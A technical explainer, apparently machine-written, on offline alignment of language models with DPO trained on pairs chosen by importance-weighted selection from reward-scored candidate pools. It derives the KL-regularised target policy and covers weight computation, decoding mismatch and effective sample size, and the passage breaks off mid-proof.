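# Aligning language models offline with DPO on importance-sampled responses

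## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Here, aligning a language model means changing it so that its responses do well by some measure of what people want. A pre-trained model only continues text. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate good example answers, then train it on comparisons between answers. The classical method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model on those comparisons to give responses a numerical score, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Under PPO, the language model generates new responses throughout training.

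The method keeps the reward model, but the language model generates all its responses once, before training, instead of repeatedly during training. Importance weights correct for the fact that these responses came from the model before it was improved. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a classification loss on preferred and rejected responses, then trains the model.

No published study seems to have compared this exact combination with PPO, so most evidence about its performance comes from similar methods. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, use the same weights with a different loss. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, present RSO, which uses the DPO loss but selects responses by rejection sampling instead of weighting them. The derivations in this section, however, apply directly to the method.

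### The procedure in six steps

1. Sample. Take a set of prompts and a fixed model, normally the SFT model, and draw n responses to each prompt. The fixed model is the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model seen as a rule for choosing what to write), and the n responses form the prompt's candidate pool.
2. Score. Run a reward model over every prompt and response. This step needs either a ready-made reward model or a set of comparisons on which to train one.
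3. Weight. Turn the scores into weights that sum to one within each pool, by self-normalised importance sampling (SNIS). The inputs are the scores and a sampling temperature β, which sets how much the scores count. If the candidates came from some model other than the reference policy, the step also needs each response's log-probability under both models.
4. Pair. Use the weights and scores to pick a preferred and a rejected response from the pool, once or several times per prompt.
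5. Train. Make a copy of the reference policy and minimise the DPO loss on the pairs. The inputs are the pairs, the reference policy's log-probability for each response in them, and a loss coefficient γ.
6. Check. Let the trained model answer prompts that it has not seen, and compare the answers with those of the reference policy. This takes held-out prompts and a judge other than the reward model from step 2, because training has pushed the model towards whatever that reward model happens to score highly, mistakes included.

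The first four steps consist of generation and scoring, with no training of the language model, and can run in parallel on whatever hardware is free. Step 5 doesn't require keeping the reference policy in memory. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recommends computing the policy's log-probabilities over the whole dataset beforehand, which halves peak memory.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

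A comparison yields only a verdict, and the method needs a number. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and sets the probability that one response beats another to

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where r₁ and r₂ are short for the scores of the two responses and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. That small fact carries much of the later derivation.

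A reward model is a network trained on a dataset of comparisons to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under this formula. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The network is often the SFT model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO.

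Liu and colleagues built their reward model differently. It has 11 billion parameters, reads two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. To score a single response, they compare it with a fixed baseline response, whose score they set to zero, and invert the logistic function, so a 90% chance of beating the baseline becomes a score of about 2.2. On held-out comparisons, the model agreed with the human label 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for assistant dialogues. Some of the shortfall must come from people disagreeing with one another, but a model that contradicts human labels this often should not have its score maximised without restraint.

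### The objective and its solution

The restraint comes from a penalty on distance from the reference policy. RLHF with PPO and DPO share one objective, to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that π writes, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts its probability where the reference policy put little. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where pure reward maximisation would collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

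The objective has an exact solution, and the algebra is short. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, go through it line by line. Fix a prompt and write the quantity to maximise as one average over responses from π, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

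This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, since its values over all responses do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum repairs that. Let

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), where π* is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the normalising constant Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and it is the target policy in everything that follows.

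A toy case shows what the formula does. Suppose only three responses to a prompt exist.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the best response, C, still comes second, because the reference policy rarely writes it. At β = 0.5 it dominates. Liu and colleagues note that all probability goes to the response with the highest reward as β shrinks to zero, and that the target policy approaches the reference policy as β grows without bound. Two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, use this property to explain why an ideal KL-regularised optimum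 still produces less common correct answers. A response that the reference policy could never produce has target probability zero, whatever its reward.

Training is still needed even though the solution is known, because Z(x) is impractical to compute exactly for real text. It is a sum over every possible response, which means three terms in the toy case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a pass through the language model and another through the reward model. One could estimate Z(x) by sampling responses from the reference policy and averaging exp(r/β), but at small β a few rare, high-reward responses make up most of the sum, and a modest sample will usually miss them. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. Knowing Z(x) would still not be enough to write good text, because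 a language model generates token by token and the formula only rates whole responses.

Two steps of the method avoid computing Z(x). In step 3, all the weights within a pool share the unknown factor 1/Z(x), so dividing them by their sum removes it. For candidates from the reference policy, the normalized weights are a softmax of reward/β. In step 5, Z(x) cancels inside the loss.

### From the solution to the DPO loss

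Rafailov and colleagues read the formula for the target policy backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is thus β times the log of how much more probable the target policy makes it than the reference policy did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and it drops out:

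$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell^*(y_1)-\ell^*(y_2)]\big),\qquad\text{with the log-ratio}\quad \ell^*(y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Both log-ratios come from probabilities that a language model can compute for a given response. The last move is to replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, and to make the observed preferences as likely as possible:

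$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The derivation gives γ = β, and standard DPO keeps them equal. Liu and colleagues set them separately because β controls which responses enter the data, while γ controls how strongly the loss pushes the model to fit the labels. Their default runs used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05.

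This is the reward-model training loss with γ log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They also prove that the substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Under those assumptions, every such family of rewards contains one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). If the loss reached its minimum over ideal data, the trained model would be the target policy.

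The derivation's "ideal data" includes the assumption that labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a response that scores one point lower still wins 27% of its comparisons. Pipelines that label with a reward model often name the higher-scoring response the winner every time. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. With such labels, the loss on a pair has no minimum at any finite gap between the two log-ratios. It keeps falling slightly as the gap widens, even past the gap that the target policy would have. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the gap grows, and minimizing the loss no longer yields the target policy.

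### What the gradient does to each response

The gradient of the loss is

$$-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

with r̂ for the implicit reward. A training step moves against it. The bracket with the two gradients therefore pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, by the same factor. The σ term in front sets how hard. At the start the model equals the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair pulls with strength 0.5. Once the model ranks a pair correctly with a margin of four, the strength has dropped to 0.02. A pair that it ranks wrongly by two pulls with 0.88. Training effort thus drifts towards the pairs that the model still gets wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without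 this factor can make the language model degenerate.

DPO can reduce its loss without making preferred responses more probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so if the preferred response loses 2 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 10, the loss improves as much as if the preferred response had gained 8 and the rejected one had not changed. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of preference training for speech models, notes that DPO does not explicitly require the preferred response to become more probable relative to the reference policy. Lambert describes the pattern where both probabilities fall, the rejected one faster. The probability they lose goes to other responses, for which the data contains no preference judgments. Lanchantin and colleagues caution that no theorem ties a given drop in the DPO loss to a given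 rise in expected reward.

### The gap between reused pairs and a generation loop

The DPO derivation does not require the two responses in a pair to come from any particular source. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which the reference policy generates both responses and people label them, but they add that in practice one would rather reuse a public preference dataset. The responses in such a dataset often come from other models. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a stand-in reference policy on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch with that model. Reusing existing data became the norm, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DPO data as typically a static set from a separate model or from human annotators.

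Liu and colleagues object to this on statistical grounds. They argue that fitting the loss amounts to estimating the target policy, and that the right data for estimating a distribution are draws from it. They write that maximum likelihood requires pairs from the target policy, which seems too strong. The preference formula above holds for any two responses to a prompt, so given unlimited data, a flexible enough model and Bradley-Terry labels, pairs from any source with broad enough coverage would yield the same policy. But real datasets hold a few pairs per prompt, and a comparison between two responses that the finished model would hardly ever write gives little information about how to rank the ones it would. Finite data should therefore still be concentrated where the target policy assigns high probability, and the method needs only this weaker claim.

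PPO does not have this problem, because it learns from what the current model writes. But it has to generate responses throughout training and, by Liu and colleagues' count, requires four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model. *WPO* (2024), a paper on reweighting preference pairs, also identifies sampling from the policy during training as a main reason this approach is resource-intensive.

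Weighting a fixed pool of responses approximates sampling from the target policy without generating new text. The target policy differs from the reference policy only by the factor exp(r/β)/Z(x), so responses from the reference policy, reweighted by that factor, can stand in for responses from the target policy. The target policy would produce a high-weight response more often than the reference policy would, so choosing pair members by weight brings the training data closer to the distribution that the loss is meant to estimate. Simpler pipelines omit the weights. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also samples responses from an SFT model, scores them, pairs them and trains with DPO, but it picks pair members by their position in each prompt's reward distribution.

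The quality of the stand-in is limited by the responses in the pool. In the toy case above, eight draws from the reference policy miss response C 43% of the time, and weighting cannot recover a response that was never sampled. PPO could still sample C later in training, as its policy changes. Xiao and Zhu make the general point that a fixed dataset allows no exploration, while online methods can find solutions that were not in the data collected beforehand.

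These regimes are usually named for how often the model writes new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues define them by s, the number of training steps between updates of the generating model to the current weights. Offline training never updates the generator (s is infinite), online training updates it at every step (s = 1), and semi-online training lies between, with s at 5, 10 or 100 in their experiments. PPO is at or near the online end, while DPO can run anywhere on the scale because its loss does not depend on how the responses were produced. The six-step method is offline because its only pool of responses dates from before training. The main version of Pandey and colleagues' algorithm is semi-online because it replaces its generator with the current model every 250 gradient steps. The gains in its headline results therefore come partly from fresh samples, not from the weights alone.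 They also trained a variant that draws all its candidates from the reference policy, which is a fairer test of weighting alone.

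## Sampling candidates and computing their weights

A pool of scored responses can substitute for samples from the target policy if each response is weighted correctly. The formulas for these weights apply directly to DPO on importance-sampled responses, but the measurements in this section come from related methods, mostly reinforcement learning and algorithms that use similar weights to choose text during generation.

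### From importance sampling to a softmax

Suppose one wants the average of some quantity f(y) over responses from the target policy, such as their mean reward or mean length. Nobody can draw from the target policy directly, but one can draw from a proposal q. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the sum changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[f(y)]=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right].$$

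This is importance sampling, and the ratio π*/q is the importance weight. A response that the target policy writes three times as often as the proposal counts three times. Substituting the formula for the target policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\frac{w(y)}{Z(x)},\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

One can compute w for any candidate, but not Z(x). However, Z(x) is itself an average over the proposal, because summing q(y | x)w(y) over all responses gives exactly the sum that defines Z(x). The mean of w over the pool therefore estimates it, and dividing by that estimate leaves

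$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[f(y)]\approx\sum_{i=1}^n \bar w_i\,f(y_i),\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(y_j)}.$$

This is self-normalised importance sampling. When the candidates come from the reference policy, q equals π_ref, the first factor of w is one, and the weights become a softmax of the rewards divided by β:

$$\bar w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^n\exp(r_j/\beta)}.$$

The weight formula contains no response probabilities because the sampling has already taken them into account. In the toy case with responses A, B and C, ten draws from the reference policy contain on average six As, three Bs and one C. At β = 1, each A has an unnormalised weight of 1, each B 2.72 and each C 7.39. The totals are 6, 8.15 and 7.39, or 28%, 38% and 34% of the sum, which are the target probabilities. One therefore shouldn't delete duplicate responses before weighting, because keeping only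 one of the six As would undercount A sixfold relative to C.

For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the ratio of two weights at β = 1 is the odds that the first response beats the second. A smaller β exaggerates those odds by raising them to the power 1/β. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, describe soft best-of-n, which uses the same softmax at generation time to output one candidate drawn according to its weight.

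### Eight candidates by hand

The example pool has eight candidates sampled from the reference policy, with scores from 2.0 down to −1.5 in steps of 0.5. At β = 1, the exponentials of the scores sum to 18.44, so the top candidate has a weight of 7.39/18.44, or about 0.40. The weights in the other two columns are computed the same way, after dividing each score by that column's β.

| Score | exp(score) | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
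|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.401 | 0.632 | 0.993 |
| 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.243 | 0.233 | 0.007 |
| 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.147 | 0.086 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.089 | 0.031 | below 0.001 |
| 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.012 | below 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.033 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |
| −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.020 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.012 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

An extra half point of reward multiplies a response's weight by 1.65 at β = 1, by 2.72 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.1. The lower half of the pool has 12% of the total weight at β = 1 and less than 2% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, a single response has nearly all the weight.

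We can also use the weights to estimate the target policy's mean reward. The unweighted mean of the eight scores, 0.25, estimates the reference policy's mean reward. The weighted mean, which estimates the target policy's, is 1.30 at β = 1, 1.71 at β = 0.5 and just under 2.00 at β = 0.1. The last estimate can't exceed 2.0, even if the true value does, because no candidate scored higher.

### Bias in small pools

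The estimates are biased for any finite n but consistent, meaning that they approach the true value as n grows. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states both properties for importance sampling over whole strings, and adds that the estimate of the normalising constant alone is unbiased. The bias arises because each estimate divides one average by another over the same candidates, and the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values.

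The bias is worst with a pool of one, where the single candidate has weight 1 whatever its reward, so the weighting corrects nothing. In the toy case at β = 1, the reference policy's mean reward is 0.50 and the target policy's is 1.06. Averaged over many pools, the estimate of the target's mean reward is 0.50 for pools of one, 0.69 for pools of two, 0.95 for pools of eight and 1.05 for pools of 64. The estimates are biased towards the reference policy because many small pools contain no C, which leaves no high-reward candidate to weight. An estimate from a single pool can be much further off than these averages.

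How much this bias matters depends on how the weights are used. Pandey and colleagues, who train on the weights directly, warn that a biased gradient often optimises a different objective from the intended one, but prove that their own loss still has the target policy as its only minimum. Their proof does not cover DPO on pairs. However, DPO on pairs depends less on the weights, because they only determine which responses enter the pairs and so, in the ideal case, do not change the optimum of the DPO loss. With a finite dataset, the bias makes the responses in the pairs somewhat weaker than draws from the target policy.

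### Candidates from another model

Sometimes the candidates come from a model other than the reference policy, perhaps a smaller and cheaper one, or an earlier version whose responses are already on disk. Then the factor π_ref/q stays in the weight. On a log scale, the unnormalised weight is

$$\log w(y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x).$$

At β = 1, one unit of log-probability (one nat) counts as much as one point of reward. Suppose the best of the eight candidates is one nat more probable under the proposal than under the reference policy, and the other seven are equally probable under both. Its weight at β = 1 drops from 0.40 to 0.20, and the second-best candidate now has the largest weight, 0.33. Over a 200-token response, a one-nat difference averages only 0.005 nats per token.

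Long responses make this correction unreliable. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log of π_ref/q is a sum with one term per token. If each term varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the terms are roughly independent, the sum over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 2. A candidate whose log ratio is one standard deviation above average then gets about seven times the weight of an average one with the same reward. For a 10,000-token reasoning trace, the standard deviation is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. The weights then depend far more on how the two models happen to disagree about each response than on any realistic difference in reward.

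Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where the standard remedy is to weight each token's contribution to the gradient by its own ratio. Choosing pairs requires one weight for the whole response, so that approximation doesn't help here. Pandey and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, which makes the ratios vary far less, but the averaged ratios no longer give the weight derived above.

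*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) reports a related drift in an algorithm that favours responses to which the model assigns high probability. Even with the per-token proposal that the paper proves best, the weights of parallel candidates diverge, because only some candidates pass through stretches where the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The algorithm copies high-weight candidates and discards low-weight ones during generation, which is impossible with a pool of finished responses.

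The correction also requires that the proposal be able to produce every response that has positive probability under the target policy. Rowan and Khisti relax this condition by drawing from several models, so that only the models' combined output has to cover the target. They divide by the average of the models' probabilities for each candidate. Among the valid schemes they consider, this one minimises their bound on the error when every model contributes the same number of samples, but it requires every model to compute the probability of every candidate. Their experiments weight single reasoning steps rather than whole solutions, and when the chosen step scores below a threshold, the system samples from the main model instead of the draft models.

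For whole responses, the reference policy is the safest proposal distribution whenever sampling from it is feasible, because the softmax then contains no probability ratios that could introduce errors.

### What decoding settings do to the pool

That argument assumes that the candidates follow the reference policy's probabilities, which is false under common generation settings. The decoding temperature T, which is unrelated to β, raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.7, a choice between two tokens with probabilities 90% and 10% becomes a choice between 96% and 4%. A response that takes the 10% option at five such points appears about 80 times less often than it would under the reference policy, other things being equal. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for lowering the temperature,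 which is that it makes text more coherent, though less diverse.

A low temperature makes unlikely responses rarer without removing them, as *When are likely answers right?* (2026) points out, whereas truncation removes them. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common variants of truncation. Top-k keeps the k most probable next tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p, and min-p keeps every token with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. All other tokens get probability zero, so a response that contains one of them at that point cannot be sampled.

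Truncated sampling removes little probability at each token, but the losses compound over a response. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, sampled from a 2-billion-parameter model with top-k at 20 followed by top-p at 0.95, and the remaining tokens held 99% of the probability on average. If that figure held at every position, truncation would leave only 13% of the 200-token responses that the untruncated model writes (0.99 to the power 200). Many of the excluded responses presumably differ only slightly from ones that remain, so less content is lost than this percentage implies. A length limit also cuts responses off. In the same study, about 30% of the 2B model's answers to mathematics problems reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and unfinished answers are poor inputs for a reward model.

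If one samples this way and still applies the plain softmax, the weighted pool approximates a different target, proportional to q(y | x) exp(r/β), where the altered distribution q replaces the reference policy. The softmax formula looks the same either way. Liu and colleagues sampled their candidates at temperature 0.7 with top-k at 40, and their acceptance rule depends only on the rewards. RSO's pairs therefore approximate a target built on a sharpened and truncated SFT model, while its loss compares the policy with the SFT model itself. As with the bias, this affects which pairs enter the loss more than it affects the loss's ideal optimum. The pairs become more uniform, and the training data contains no comparisons for the responses that truncation excluded.

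One remedy is to compute the true q and use the general weight. For temperature, this requires the full next-token distribution at every position. Dividing a response's total log-probability by 0.7 isn't enough, because temperature sampling rescales at every token and the rescaling depends on the text so far. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) makes the same distinction. For truncation, Wang and colleagues show that the ratio at each token is the share of probability that truncation kept at that position. Multiplying these shares gives correct relative weights among the responses that can still be sampled, but these weights have the high variance of a long product.

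It is simpler to avoid the mismatch by sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, as *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of asynchronous reinforcement learning, did. The alternative is to keep the sampling settings and treat the altered distribution as the reference policy, applying the same temperature and truncation to the log-probabilities in the loss. Wang and colleagues tested the equivalent fix in reinforcement learning. With truncated sampling and an uncorrected learner, a 9-billion-parameter model's held-out accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% in ten steps. When the learner computed its probabilities over only the tokens left after truncation, accuracy rose to 84.2%, although part of that gain may be recovery from earlier uncorrected training. In online training a mismatch can compound from step to step, so its effect on a single fixed pool of responses could be much smaller. Wang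 and colleagues also surveyed reinforcement-learning frameworks and technical reports, and 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampler trained with an uncorrected mismatch, so published recipes are not a safe source of defaults.

### Scores and stored numbers

Exponentials overflow easily. At β = 0.1, the top score of 2.0 requires exp(20), about 485 million, but the largest value the common 16-bit half-precision format can represent is 65,504. The standard fix is to subtract the largest r/β in the pool from every candidate's r/β before exponentiating. The top candidate then gets exp(0) = 1, the others get values between 0 and 1, and the normalised weights don't change. With the general weight, one subtracts the largest log w instead.

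Subtracting the maximum doesn't change the normalised weights, and neither does any other per-prompt offset. Adding a constant c to every score in a pool multiplies every unnormalised weight by exp(c/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are normalised. Liu and colleagues could therefore measure each prompt's scores relative to a randomly sampled response. The cancellation is exact only to the extent that their pairwise model follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Where it doesn't, changing the baseline response can also change the gaps between candidates' scores.

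The scale of the scores does not cancel, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The β = 0.5 column in the table therefore also gives the weights at β = 1 for a reward model whose scores have twice the spread. A value of β from one paper is a poor guide to the right value for another reward model. Standardising the scores within each prompt, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, removes differences in scale between reward models, but it also gives every prompt its own effective β. If eight candidates are almost equally good and their scores differ only by noise, standardising magnifies the noise until it looks like a real difference. Dividing all scores by one standard deviation computed over the whole dataset avoids this problem.

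A length bias in the reward model doesn't cancel either, because it differs between candidates for the same prompt. If a reward model adds half a point for every extra 100 tokens, regardless of quality, a response 100 tokens longer than an equally good one gets 1.65 times its weight at β = 1, 2.7 times at β = 0.5 and 148 times at β = 0.1. Comparing the weighted mean length of each pool with its plain mean length is an easy check for this bias. The two may differ because the better answers really are longer, but a gap that persists on prompts where a short answer is clearly enough suggests that the reward model is the cause.

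Pandey and colleagues cache each response's log-probabilities under the proposal and the reference policy, its reward and its normalised weight.

Those log-probabilities should not simply be taken from the software that generated the text. Wang and colleagues point out that vLLM, a widely used generation engine, by default returns log-probabilities from before truncation, so a correction based on them equals exactly one and hides the mismatch. Generation and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the two agreed closely early in training and diverged as the policy sharpened. A fixed pool from an unchanged model resembles the early phase, but an average gap of 0.001 nats per token still adds up to half a nat over 500 tokens. If the training software computes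 the reference log-probabilities in one pass over the finished pool, the log-ratios in the DPO loss start at zero, as they should. Keeping the raw rewards as well as the weights makes it possible to recompute the weights for a new β in seconds, without generating or scoring anything again.

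## Choosing the temperature and the number of candidates

Changing β takes almost no extra compute, whereas a larger n requires more generation and scoring. The two have to be chosen together, because a small β makes the target policy concentrate on responses that the reference policy rarely generates, and a small pool will probably contain none of them. The theorems in this section concern a single response drawn from a pool by weight, so they apply directly to the method's selection step but not to the DPO training that follows. The experiments published with them use synthetic distributions or select text at generation time.

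### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how many candidates still count after weighting:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^n \bar w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. For the pool of eight candidates weighted earlier, the squared weights at β = 1 sum to 0.254, which gives a value of 3.9.

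| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Chance that two draws pick the same candidate | 25% | 46% | 99% |
| Exponential of the weights' entropy | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The second row is the inverse of the first. If two candidates are drawn from the pool independently and by weight, both draws pick candidate i with probability w̄ᵢ², so the probability that they pick the same candidate is the sum of the squared weights. The effective sample size is therefore useful for building pairs, because a response paired with itself gives DPO no training signal. At β = 0.1, two weighted draws would almost never yield a usable pair. *Independent Resampling Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2016) describes the same problem in another field, where repeated draws from one weighted pool keep returning the same few samples, and calls it support shrinkage.

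The third row is an alternative from *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), the exponential of the weights' entropy, exp(−Σ w̄ᵢ log w̄ᵢ). It also ranges from 1 to n, but one dominant weight affects it less.

The effective sample size also depends on how unequal the unnormalised weights are. Within a pool of n candidates, it is exactly n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The eight weights at β = 1 have a CV² of 1.03, so the effective sample size is about four.

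### Soft best-of-n sampling

Soft best-of-n draws a single candidate according to the SNIS weights. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) named the method and analysed it for language models. Rubin had proposed the idea in 1987 as sampling/importance resampling, as *On convergence of importance sampling and other properly weighted samples* recounts.

As β shrinks to zero, all the weight moves to the top candidate, and the procedure becomes best-of-n, which always returns the highest-scoring response. As β grows without bound, the weights become equal, and the procedure has no effect, because a candidate picked uniformly from n samples of the reference policy is just a sample of the reference policy. For values in between, β sets the target policy, and a larger n brings the distribution of the drawn response closer to it.

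In best-of-n, n sets both the temperature and the number of candidates. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that when no two responses tie, best-of-n multiplies a response's reference probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. The result is exactly the target policy for the reward log u, rather than the original reward, at a temperature of 1/(n − 1). Adding candidates therefore changes the target policy, which depends on the order of the rewards but not on the sizes of their differences. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* illustrates the drawback with three possible responses, the best of which has a reference probability of 5%. Best-of-n gets less reward than it could for its distance from the reference policy until n reaches about 50, while soft best-of-n stays near the optimal trade-off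 at every n if β is not too small.

### How close one draw comes to the target policy

Write π_n for the distribution of the drawn response when every draw uses a fresh pool of n. The main theorem of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_n)\le\log\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right),$$

where CV is now the coefficient of variation of exp(r/β) over all responses of the reference policy, not only those in one pool. A bound of the same form for importance samplers had already appeared in *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling* (2015).

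The proof takes three steps. First, write down π_n. The drawn response can come from any of the n positions in the pool, and all positions contribute equally, so

$$\pi_n(y)=n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{e^{r(y)/\beta}+\sum_{j=2}^{n}e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}\right],$$

where the average runs over the other n − 1 candidates. Second, replace the random denominator by its mean, e^(r(y)/β) + (n − 1)Z. Because 1/x is a convex function, this can only lower the right-hand side. Dividing the target probability by the result gives

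$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_n(y)}\le\frac{\rho(y)+n-1}{n},\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

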